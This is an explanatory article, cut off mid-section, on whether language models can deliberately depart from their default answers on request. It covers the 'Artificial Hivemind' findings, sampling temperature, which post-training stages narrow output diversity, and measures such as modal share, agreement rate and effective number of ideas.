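# Can language models deliberately depart from their own learned defaults on request?

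## What a default is, and what would count as departing from it

Many requests to large language models, such as those for a metaphor, a story or a name, have many acceptable answers. Yet a model given the same open request many times tends to repeat a few answers. The best-known example is metaphors about time. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for one, 50 times each, and the dominant group of answers compared time to a river. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found a river in about four in five answers. Thieves, weavers and sculptors were much less common.

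A user who wants something really different could use one of the prompts that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, which tells the model to consider what most language models would produce and "then deliberately choose a different approach". If the model answers with a thief, the request may have worked. But models also sometimes answer with a thief when nobody has asked for anything different, and a thief could be the stock answer to requests for originality. Telling these cases apart requires some idea of how a model arrives at an answer.

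### From probabilities to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024), in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, write it like this:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/t)}$$

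Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $t$ is the temperature, a number that the user or the operator sets. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce different answers.

Take an invented case. The text so far is "Time is a", and only three continuations matter: *river* with a score of 5, *thief* with 3 and *weaver* with 2. At temperature 1 their probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%. At temperature 2 they are 63%, 23% and 14%. At 0.5, *river* takes 98%, and at temperature 0, which in practice means always taking the likeliest token, it is certain. The order stays the same throughout. Dividing every score by the same number can shrink the lead of *river*, but it cannot put *thief* in front.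 (Over a whole answer, which takes many such draws, the ranking can shift somewhat.)

A real vocabulary is far larger, and most of its tokens would be wrong in any given place. A higher temperature makes those tokens more likely too. If we add 100,000 unsuitable tokens to the example, each with a score of −12, their combined probability is about a third of one percent at temperature 1 and about 93% at temperature 2. Operators therefore often exclude the least likely tokens before sampling. For instance, top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to more than $p$. Jiang and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 and a $p$ of 0.9 for their metaphors.

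The scores come from training, which has two broad phases. Developers first train a network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text rather than answering it. Given "Write a metaphor about time.", it may well continue with another writing exercise. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example answers, then on comparisons in which people or other models preferred one answer to another, and then by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network according to the grades its own answers receive. A model reliably treats "do something different" as an instruction only after post-training. Post-training also changes how probability is spread over the possible answers, so a repetitive habit could come from either phase.

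Each token a model generates becomes part of the text, so earlier words change the odds of later ones. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a line such as "the obvious choice is a river" makes a different answer more likely. So there is at least one way a request could move a model off its usual answer.

### A default belongs to a distribution

A default is the answer, or the narrow group of answers, that a model gives most often to a prompt that doesn't ask for anything unusual. Sending the same prompt many times and counting the answers, grouped by content, approximates the distribution of the model's answers. The most common answer in the samples is the modal answer, and the fraction of samples it makes up is the modal share. If the prompt asks for a river, for example, a single answer is little evidence of a default, because a river's share of the answers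 is what makes it one.

A small sample can make a model seem to have a default when it has none, because some answer will always be the most frequent. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, gave models puzzles with several correct solutions and called the most frequent valid one in 32 requests the default. If a model chose evenly between two solutions, the more frequent one would still average about 57% of 32 draws, so they measure concentration from that level. Four draws are much less reliable, since an answer with a true share of one half will fill all four one time in sixteen. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, had identified 144 apparent habits of individual models from four samples each, and then drew 20 samples for each habit. The habitual answer's median share was 90%. Most of the habits were real, but four samples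 were too few to establish that.

Defaults also depend on the exact prompt, so it makes little sense to describe a model's default colour without saying how someone asked for it. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) surveyed one-word answers from 105 models. When asked for a gemstone, the models answered diamond 30% of the time, but when 44 of them were asked for "a precious stone", they answered diamond 88% of the time. The format of the reply can matter too. Claude Fable 5 never answered cerulean when asked for a colour in ordinary chat, but it always did when the prompt requested the reply in JSON, a data format that software reads.

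A model's default also doesn't have to match what other models would answer. Cheddar is the most common cheese in the census, but Claude Fable 5 gave gouda eight times out of eight, so gouda is its default and cheddar would be a departure.

A departure is an answer that differs in content from the model's default for the same task, and that the model gives because the user requested a departure. Showing that the request caused the difference requires two sets of samples, one with the request and one with a neutral prompt that matches it except that it does not ask for a different answer. Suppose thieves make up 5% of the answers to the neutral prompt and 60% of the answers to the request. Then at least 55 of every 60 thieves in the second set are due to the changed prompt, although it is impossible to tell which 55.

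### Four things that look like a departure

**Stylistic variation** changes the wording, tone or format of an answer but keeps the underlying idea or choice. "Time is a river that never runs backwards" and "We are leaves on the current of the hours" share almost no words, but both compare time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues separated the thing a metaphor compares time to from the point it makes with the comparison, and they counted 49 different points made with the river alone. Some of these may strike a reader as fresh, but none departs from the default if the image is the choice that matters. Experimenters need to decide how finely to group the answers before they count, because nothing in the answers determines this. A coarser grouping would fold *ocean* and *tide* into *river*, and a finer one would split *river* into several images.

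**Random noise** can produce unusual answers without any request. An occasional thief among the answers to the neutral prompt comes from the tail of the distribution, though it is easily mistaken for originality. In Parikh's census, WizardLM-2 ranked fifth of 105 models for unusual answers at temperature 1 but was the most conventional at temperature 0, so its unusual answers came from random sampling. Neither those answers nor Claude Fable 5's stable preference for gouda is a departure from a default.

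A higher temperature makes thieves more frequent, but it is a setting outside the prompt and affects every answer alike. It also works poorly. Peeperkorn and colleagues found that temperature was only weakly linked to the novelty of Llama 2-Chat's stories and moderately linked to their incoherence. *LLM Discussion* (2024) reports more varied text but no higher creativity scores, and unrecognizable symbols at temperatures of 1.6 and above. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025), which scores originality and quality together, reports that OLMo-7B's score rises at first but loses that gain as the temperature increases further. *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for LLaMA3-8B, with a noticeably lower proportion of valid molecules at 1.25 and 1.5.

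Those are all older or smaller models, and users can no longer set the temperature for many recent ones. When Parikh requested temperature 0, 47 of the 105 models as served showed no drop in the spread of their answers, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores. Users can still change the prompt, which can replace the top answer with another, something a change of temperature cannot easily do. When Parikh switched the models from chat to JSON, many defaults changed, but the number of distinct answers per sample hardly did (0.42 before, 0.39 after).

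**Obedience to a stated alternative** is the remaining case. A model asked to "write a metaphor that compares time to a thief" will use a thief, but the user chose that alternative. Hou and Tang tested three models (Qwen3-1.7B, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b) on puzzles with six solutions. When the models were free to give any of the six, the solution that came last in a fixed listing made up only 4–10% of their answers. When added facts ruled out all but one target solution, the models gave the target 95–100% of the time on average, wherever it stood in the listing. The models could therefore produce the rare solutions, but this result doesn't show whether they would have found one if told only to avoid the usual solution. Requests such as "compare time to something in a kitchen" fall between these two extremes, because the user excludes the river but leaves part of the choice to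 the model.

### Recognizing, withholding, choosing

To depart from a default on request, a model must be able to recognize the default, withhold it, and choose something else that still fits the task. It can lack any one of these abilities and have the other two.

A model's default is hard for the model itself to recognize. An experimenter sees it by drawing dozens of samples, but the model answers within one conversation and has no record of the others. It may have learned from its training text that the river is a cliché, or its network may carry some usable information about its own probabilities. These two sources agree about the river, but for cheese they would suggest different answers to Claude Fable 5, since general knowledge about popular cheeses points to cheddar and its own habit is gouda. The most direct evidence on whether models can recognize their defaults comes from self-prediction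 experiments, in which a model predicts its answer to a given prompt. Tasks in which copies of one model must each avoid the others' answers are also relevant.

The useful experiments on withholding tell the model what its default is. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) had 20 models write stories, in which names such as Elara and Elias recurred constantly. An instruction to avoid clichéd names did not reduce the repetition, but a list of the model's own 20 most frequent names, with an instruction not to use them, clearly did. With the list, the model no longer has to recognize its default names, and it mostly succeeds in withholding them. The vaguer instruction is therefore unlikely to have failed because the models cannot suppress a name. Instructions that contradict trained habits test the same ability against stronger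 habits.

A model can offer alternatives and still include its default. Of the 750 responses that Schaeffer and colleagues collected with a neutral prompt for a time metaphor, 132 offered several metaphors, and 79 of those included a river.

A model can manage the other two steps and still choose a bad replacement. If it is asked for a metaphor other than a river and writes a shopping list, it has avoided the river but hasn't written a metaphor. The replacement may also be acceptable but become a new habit. This is called displacement, and it happened when a list of names was forbidden and new names became favourites. Evidence on the ability to choose a replacement comes from requests for unusual answers and from experiments in which a model lists candidates or has to choose at random. Hou and Tang's puzzle results are evidence against one simple explanation of failure, that the model has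 no alternatives it could produce.

### A first definition of "deliberate"

As a working definition, a departure is deliberate if the request causes the change and the change is aimed at the model's own default. Comparison with a neutral prompt tests the first condition. Testing the second requires a case where the default changes, to see whether the answer the model avoids changes too. For example, Claude Fable 5's default colour is cerulean in JSON but not in chat, so when asked for an unexpected colour, it should avoid cerulean in JSON but has no reason to in chat.

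A request can be worded in a way that doesn't target the model's own default. The prompt from Schaeffer and colleagues refers to what "most language models" would produce. If Claude Fable 5 were given that prompt about cheese, it would still be allowed to answer gouda, which is its default. An experiment with that prompt can show that a model moved away from common answers without showing that it took account of its own default.

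The definition does not require intention or awareness in the human sense. One could also object to it on the grounds that every answer is the default for some prompt, so the answer to a prompt asking for something different is a default too.

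## How narrow the defaults are, and where in training they arise

The river is a strong default, but a metaphor about time is only one request, and *Artificial Hivemind* covers many more. Jiang and colleagues searched WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and kept about 26,000 requests that have many acceptable answers. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They report results for 25 of the models in detail.

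To compare so many texts, the researchers used an embedding model, a network that turns each text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar content. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have almost nothing in common. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used several of the same phrases to describe a phone case.

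Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers to each request and picked out the 50 that were most alike. On average, those 50 came from about eight models, whereas they would all have come from one if every model had its own repertoire.

### The dispute over the baseline

Whether 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues compare it with pairs of answers to different requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the measurement on answers from 43 of the original models and got a median of 0.11. Only about one such pair in 2,000 exceeds 0.8. But any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, vocabulary and format even if their ideas differ, whereas a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about doubling the oxygen in the air share none of these.

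A fairer baseline is the similarity between two answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated it in two ways. For 50 requests, a clustering algorithm grouped the answers by their embeddings, and pairs from different groups had a median similarity of 0.72. For 15 requests, Claude Fable 5 sorted the answers by core idea, using only their text, and pairs with different ideas had a median of 0.70. About 0.6 of the 0.69 gap between the old baseline and the 0.8 threshold therefore comes from answering the same request, and would remain even if no model ever repeated an idea.

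Sharing a request does not explain the whole effect. Among pairs with different ideas, 20% score above 0.8 when Claude Fable 5 sorts the answers and 32% when the algorithm does. Jiang and colleagues report 61.2% for pairs of answers by one model to one request, which is 3.1 or 1.9 times as high. If the shared request explained everything, the proportions would be about equal. The 61.2% comes from a run with a sampling method meant to increase variety, so ordinary settings should give at least as large a gap. The new baseline may also be too strict, because every answer behind it came from a model. If models share a style that makes even their different ideas look alike, that style raises the baseline.

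Schaeffer and colleagues also correct the description of the metaphors. Jiang and colleagues saw two clusters, rivers and weavers, but 90% of the answers from the 43 original models contain a river and only 3% a weaver, while many other images appear rarely. Time also makes the defaults look narrower than they usually are, since only one of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried had a more dominant idea. Across all twelve, the most common idea made up 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify, a much weaker default than the river.

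### Are people more varied?

People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that makes the comparison four times in five might just be reproducing a human habit. Neither team had human answers to check this against. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers, but left out the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

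Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) partly fill the gap in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They took 390 requests in 13 languages from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Each request had about three human answers, and they drew 50 more answers to each from 23 open-weight models. The average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.657 between answers from different people. The fair comparison is between different models and different people, a difference of 0.093. Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in every language except Basque, where the reverse was true.

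It is hard to tell how much of that gap comes from differences in ideas, because the models wrote about four times as much as the volunteers, and probably in a more uniform style. Length, at least, does not explain why one model's answers are so alike. When Davey and colleagues cut every text to 500 characters and counted shared four-letter sequences, a model's answers still overlapped with each other about twice as much as people's did.

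*The One-Word Census* compared models' one-word answers, which leave no room for style, with surveys from around 2004 in which American undergraduates listed members of a category. Parikh counted only the first item on each student's list. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of 20 categories. Oak made up 95% of the models' trees and 31% of the students'. Part of this difference could come from asking each model eight times, so Parikh also gave each model a single vote in the 14 categories with complete data. The top answer then took 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the students'. The effective number of answers (how many equally common answers would give the same entropy) was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for students. The students' task was slightly different because they were writing lists. They were also a narrow group, and a broader one would probably have given more varied answers.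 At least for simple categories, then, the models are not just reproducing the spread of human answers.

### Shared defaults and individual ones

Parikh ran the first version of this census in July 2026 with 44 models and 31 questions. Oak made up 94% of the answers about trees. When the models were asked only to pick a word, 41% of the answers were *serendipity*. By October the census had grown to 105 models and 96 questions, and *serendipity* had reached 46%. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. Answers in other categories were more varied. For example, honesty was the most common virtue, with only 23% of the answers.

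Neither word frequency nor the one-word format explains these defaults. The top answer was the most frequent candidate in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories, and *serendipity* ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models picked. When Parikh dropped the length limit, oak made up 95% of the first trees that models named.

Other defaults belong to one model or a few. Claude Fable 5 named mango as a fruit and gouda as a cheese eight times out of eight, while most models named apple as the fruit. Parikh measures this individuality in bits, based on how unlikely a model's answers are among those of all the other models. At 1 bit, a model's typical answer has a probability of one half among the other models' answers, and each further bit halves that probability. Claude Opus 4.5 is the most conventional of the 105 models at 1.00 bits, and Claude Fable 5 scores 1.76. Models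 that avoid the most common answer still tend to choose the same alternative, and 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard.

Newer models are not clearly less conventional. The GPT and Gemini families have become more conventional, with scores falling from 2.06 for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 2.11 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1.13 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Claude's later models became less conventional, but unevenly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 1.98, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 score 1.35 and 1.30. Written reasoning doesn't help by itself, since 22 of the 25 models that can run with or without it gave more conventional answers with it.

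Individual models' defaults also often change with the output format. When Parikh resampled the 144 apparent habits of individual models, the answers shifted significantly between chat and JSON for 53% of them, and 29% reverted outright in JSON to the most common answer across all 44 models. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Fable 5 both answered mango every time in chat. In JSON, GPT-5.6 Terra switched to apple every time, while Claude Fable 5 kept mango in 19 of 20 answers. New habits also appeared in JSON. Claude Fable 5 never named carpenter as an occupation in chat but did so 90% of the time in JSON.

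The shared defaults mostly survived the change of format and grew stronger. The top answer stayed the same in 28 of 31 categories, and the share of *serendipity* rose from 41% to 64%. XML, another format that software reads, had a similar effect across the whole set of questions. The data formats YAML and CSV had no reliable effect, and plain square brackets made the answers slightly more varied. Parikh's explanation is that developers train models to answer in JSON and XML when calling software tools, and this training creates its own habits. If so, at least some defaults come from post-training.

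### How post-training can narrow the answers

Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, raises the probability of the example answers, and the model fits them best when its distribution matches theirs. If nine in ten examples about time use a river metaphor, the best-fitting model will use one nine times in ten. The examples often come from other models and carry those models' habits. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studies Olmo 3, an open family of models. The family's "Think" line learned from about 2.3 million examples, all written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

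In the next stage, preference optimization, the preferences themselves can be biased. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, summarize a finding by Zhang and colleagues (2025): annotators tend to favour the answer to which a base model gives the higher probability, even when both answers are equally correct. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias. Its effect follows from the standard solution for preference training with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

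$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ before this stage, $\pi^*$ is its probability afterwards, $r$ is the reward that stands for people's preferences, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Now suppose that several answers are equally good, but that familiarity adds $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ to the reward of each. Their quality cancels out, which leaves:

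$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

This has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the power is 2, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.5. In the earlier example, the river's share then rises from 84% to 98%, although nobody thinks the river is better. Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove the bias, because the new comparisons are biased in the same way.

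Reward models, which score answers in place of people during training, may add to the problem. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings per answer and found that reward models' scores tracked these ratings less closely among answers that people had rated about equally. Some of this drop would be expected of any imperfect score, because correlations shrink when ratings barely differ. But training still acts on how the reward model ranks those answers.

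Reinforcement learning can concentrate the answers without any bias in the reward. In its simplest form, training changes the score $z_i$ of each answer in proportion to

$$\Delta z_i \propto p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $p_i$ is the answer's current probability, $r_i$ its reward and $\bar r$ the average reward. Imagine a maths problem that a model solves by one method 60% of the time, by another 10% of the time, and gets wrong otherwise. Both methods earn a reward of 1 and errors earn 0, so the average is 0.7. The common method gets a push of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and the rare one gets 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. The gap between them widens although the reward treats them as equals. In the "Instruct" line of Olmo 3, Karouzos and colleagues found that reinforcement learning removed variety equal to 37% of the base model's on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

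### Which stage is responsible

Researchers have come to different conclusions about which training stage most reduces the variety of a model's answers. Olmo 3 is useful for studying this because its developers released a copy of the model after every stage. Karouzos and colleagues (April 2026) compared 13 of these copies, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks. They drew 16 answers to each prompt and measured variety as the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The Think line's variety was 62% below the base model's after supervised fine-tuning and barely changed after that. The Instruct line, trained on examples from more sources, was 38% below after fine-tuning and lost another 23 points in preference optimization. The two lines ended with similar variety, 38% of the base model's for Think and 34% for Instruct. The data therefore affected when the loss happened but had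 little effect on its final size.

The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the developers started Instruct's fine-tuning from the fine-tuned Think model. Instruct's outputs were therefore already narrow at the start, and its broader training examples restored some of the variety.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested models that had gone straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. These kept 93% of the variety on average, so this kind of training needn't narrow a model very much. But they solved only 50–61% of the GSM8K problems, against 93% for Think, and mistakes also add variety. Among correct answers only, over 80% of the narrowing remained on a test of following instructions, but less than 10% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. In story writing, where there are no wrong answers to remove, post-training reduced the variety of content (the distance between Think's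 stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20) but increased the variety of style (a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80).

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) attributes the narrowing to preference optimization. Liu drew ten answers to each question in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and counted the questions for which all ten fell into a single group. For Zephyr, a model built on Mistral-7B, the proportion was 0.0% at the base stage, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after preference optimization. These numbers are small for such a strong conclusion, and the measure detects only total collapse, so a model could lose most of its variety during fine-tuning without changing the result. Tülu 3, another open model, also went through preference optimization but reached only 0.5%, which Liu takes as a sign that the training recipe matters.

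In August 2026, Fortier, Chen and West argued in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the narrowing starts much earlier. They first tested Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 on Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests after each stage of post-training. After supervised fine-tuning, responses to most requests already had an average similarity above 0.7, and later stages added little. By itself this is weak evidence, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that even different ideas score about 0.7. Fortier and colleagues' other experiments, in which they counted the images in metaphors directly, are more convincing.

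Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, none of them about time or the four other topics tested. The model still developed favourite images for most of those topics, which it can't have learned from the metaphors. They then added a single example for each topic. When the example used the model's most common image, that image rose to 48–92% of answers, compared with 1–12% for the sixth most common image when the example used that instead. A single example comparing time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model kept comparing time to a river. It adopted the sandwich image only when the training data contained five to seven copies of the example.

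They also found that a few words in the style of an assistant were enough to bring out a default in base models with no fine-tuning. When the text to continue was simply "Here is a metaphor about time", Llama 3.1 8B produced varied images, including rubber bands and worms. With "Sure! Happy to help." in front, 87% of its metaphors used a river, while Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B used a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs.

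Parikh found something similar with one-word answers. Given about six popular candidates per category, base models already ranked the most popular one first in 56–68% of categories, where chance would give 17%. Supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3.1 32B did not raise that figure, but it shifted more probability onto the favourite. Fine-tuning can also create a default that the base model showed no sign of. The base model never produced *serendipity* in 199 attempts, but the fine-tuned model gave it in 14% of answers, even though the word occurs in only 395 of 2.15 million training examples.

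| Source | Model | Measure | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimization | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B Think | Variety left | 100% | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Variety left | 100% | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Liu | Zephyr | Questions with all ten answers in one group | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% | – |
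| Parikh | Olmo 3.1 32B | Answers that match the most common one among 105 models | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| Parikh | Tülu 3 8B | Answers that match the most common one among 105 models | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

Skobelev and colleagues question whether supervised fine-tuning has a direction at all. They use the agreement rate, the probability that two independently drawn answers are the same, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers. They then compare a model's rate $C(q)$ with the rate $C(p)$ in the population that supplied the examples:

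$$\mathbb{E}[C(q)] - C(p) = \operatorname{Tr}\operatorname{Cov}(q) + \|b\|^2 + 2\,p \cdot b$$

The covariance term measures how much the model's probabilities vary from one training run to the next, and $b$ is their average error. The covariance term and $\|b\|^2$ are never negative, so they can only make the model more repetitive than its examples. The term $2\,p \cdot b$ can be negative and outweigh them. Suppose the examples use a river 80% of the time and a thief 20%, an agreement rate of 0.68, but the model still splits evenly between the two. Its errors are −0.3 and +0.3, so $\|b\|^2$ is 0.18 and $2\,p \cdot b$ is −0.36. The model's agreement rate is 0.50, which is 0.18 too low, so the model is more varied than the people it should imitate.

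Skobelev and colleagues observed both outcomes when they trained small networks on invented languages. They also compared programs written by four small Gemma and Qwen models with human solutions to the same problems. Before extra fine-tuning, the models' agreement rates, measured here by how similar the programs were, ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 times the human rate. Fine-tuning on more human examples moved all four ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it. The theory predicts this because the two rates can't differ by more than the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how poorly the model's distribution fits the examples.

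This is compatible with the results from Olmo 3. If fine-tuning brings the variety of a model's answers closer to that of its examples, examples from two similar teachers will narrow it and examples from thousands of people may broaden it. The sandwich result fits too, since one example is very little data. Most plausibly, base models already lean towards certain answers, supervised fine-tuning on typical data turns many of these leanings into defaults, and preference optimization removes some of the remaining variety. How much each stage contributes depends on the training recipe. Most of the models in these experiments have between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the developers of the largest commercial models don't publish their intermediate stages, so applying this to those models is an extrapolation.

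### Whether the rarer answers are still there

Sharpening a distribution makes rare answers rarer but doesn't delete them. Models can certainly identify an orange as a fruit, even though it made up only 3 of 828 answers in Parikh's census. Retraining can also restore variety. Training Olmo 3 Instruct on broader examples recovered a median of 40% of the variety the Think model had lost. DeepSeek V3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of 96 categories, while V3.2, which descends from the same base model, did so in only 7.

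Models can also produce the alternatives without retraining. Claude Fable 5 found 37 different images in the time metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected with a neutral prompt, though 26 of them appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors at once. The models almost never used the rarer images when they gave only one metaphor.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when the model is used can't fix the loss of variety alone. Their main evidence is that switching off Think's written reasoning didn't restore any variety. But they never asked the model for a different answer, so this only tests whether variety returns without a request. According to Liu's summary, Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method from Zhang and colleagues, recovers 66.8% of the base model's variety. Schaeffer and colleagues also raised measured variety by rewording the prompt.

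The rarer answers are therefore probably still available, but a request may not elicit them evenly. When Fortier and colleagues showed a base model some metaphors about nature, the model's own metaphors shifted towards mist, seeds and fog. A request for something different also changes the context, and the new context may make another answer the most likely one.

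## How a departure is measured

When a user asks for something different, a model may spread its answers over many ideas, move most of them to a single new idea, or keep the old idea and change only the wording. To tell these outcomes apart, an experimenter samples the model's default answers many times, then samples again with the request and a third time with a neutral prompt. The experimenter compares the three sets by content and checks that the answers still complete the task.

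### Collecting the answers

The number of samples limits what an experiment can detect. If a model gives an answer 60% of the time, that answer will usually make up between 50% and 70% of 100 samples, so a drop from 60% to 55% after the request could easily be chance. Rare answers can also be mistaken for new ones, because an answer the model gives 2% of the time will be missing from more than a third of 50-sample sets taken before the request.

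Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, measured how much a model's responses to the same prompt vary. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 responses to each. This variation accounted for 11% of the variance in originality scores and 34% of the variance in the number of ideas. Grok 4.1 ranked third in average originality but wrote 66 of the responses in the top 1%, 5.5 times its expected number. Someone who sampled it once could easily have missed this. Haase and colleagues recommend at least 50 samples to study such exceptional responses.

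The neutral prompt is a control, since any rewording can change the answers. Four of the ten bottle prompts made small changes that did not ask for more originality: synonyms, a new order of information, spelling mistakes, and a rule against titles and colons. Average originality stayed about the same under all four. But under the rule against titles and colons, the proportion of unique ideas fell by 5.9 percentage points, and the models produced more than 100 exact duplicates of common ideas such as building a miniature greenhouse. When Schaeffer and colleagues changed "a metaphor about time" to "a metaphor involving time", the measured variety of the pooled answers rose slightly, although individual models' answers did not become noticeably more varied.

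A good neutral prompt therefore copies as much of the request as possible. Schaeffer and colleagues, for instance, asked the model to consider what most models would produce and then choose differently. That request is longer than the plain prompt, and it also asks the model to think first. A close match would keep the first half and then ask for the metaphor. Since thinking about the usual answer could itself have an effect, a second neutral prompt might ask the model to consider something else, such as the length of its answer. Schaeffer and colleagues compared their prompt with the plain one and with other requests for creativity, so their design can't separate the effect of asking for something different from the effect of the rest of the wording.

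### Counting the answers

The next step is to group the answers by content, which rules out measures that only compare words. *The Geometry of Creative Variability* (2025), for example, includes a measure of lexical diversity based on how many words two stories share. Two river metaphors with no words in common would get the maximum diversity score on that measure. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) tested both content-based and form-based measures on sets of generated sentences and found the content-based ones consistently more accurate.

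A person or a language model can do the grouping. Schaeffer and colleagues used Claude Fable 5 and checked its labels with a second instance that saw only the text of 100 answers. The main image identified by the second instance was among the first instance's labels every time, and 96 times out of 100 for answers from the older models. This suggests the labels are consistent, but two instances of one model could make the same mistakes. The labeller also shouldn't know which prompt produced an answer, and must apply the same rules to all three sets. Even names need a rule, because Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne are two names if the experimenter counts full names but one if only first names count.

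Suppose there are $N$ answers and idea $i$ appears in $c_i$ of them. The simplest measure is the modal share, $\max_i c_i / N$, which is the fraction of answers that use the most common idea. It ignores how the other answers are distributed. If 60 of 100 answers use the image of a river, the modal share is 60% whether the other 40 all use a thief or each use a different image.

The agreement rate, the chance that two answers are the same, takes the other answers into account:

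$$A = \frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Mozo Quesada and colleagues apply this formula to character names and call it the "Slop Ratio", and ecologists know it as Simpson's index. Subtracting 1 from each count avoids pairing an answer with itself, so a small sample doesn't look more repetitive than a large one on average. The rate is 0.52 for 60 rivers and 40 thieves, and 0.36 for 60 rivers and 40 different images. One minus the rate is how often two answers differ by chance alone, and experiments that count changed answers have to allow for this. Common ideas dominate the sum, however, and an idea that appears only once adds nothing.

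The effective number of ideas gives rare ideas more weight. With $p_i = c_i/N$, it is the exponential of the Shannon entropy:

$$D = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

The effective number of ideas is 10 for ten equally common ideas and 1 for a single idea. For the two sets above, it is 2.0 and 8.6. The measure's sensitivity to rare ideas has drawbacks. If each answer has one idea, the effective number can't exceed the number of answers, so small samples understate the variety of a model with many rare ideas. Answers that list several ideas can inflate the effective number. Schaeffer and colleagues found an effective number of 6.2 images in their time metaphors, but 1.9 among the answers that gave a single metaphor. In the older models' answers, it was 7.1, and it fell to 2.1 when the researchers left out one model that replied with long brainstorming lists.

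An effective number of 2 can mean either two equally common ideas or one dominant idea and many rare ones, so it is best to report the modal share as well.

### Old repetition and new repetition

All three measures ignore which answer is the common one. Imagine 100 answers to a plain prompt, of which 60 are A, 20 are B and the other 20 are all different. The agreement rate is

$$\frac{60\cdot 59 + 20\cdot 19}{100\cdot 99} = \frac{3920}{9900} \approx 0.396$$

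Now the user asks for something different, and the model gives C 60 times, D 20 times and 20 other answers once each. The old default, A, is gone, but the model is exactly as repetitive as before. The agreement rate is still 0.396, and the modal share and the effective number haven't changed either. Counting only A would make this look like complete success.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues separate these cases by splitting the sum in two. An answer belongs to the known set $K$ if it made up at least 2% of the model's answers before the request. Every other answer counts as emergent:

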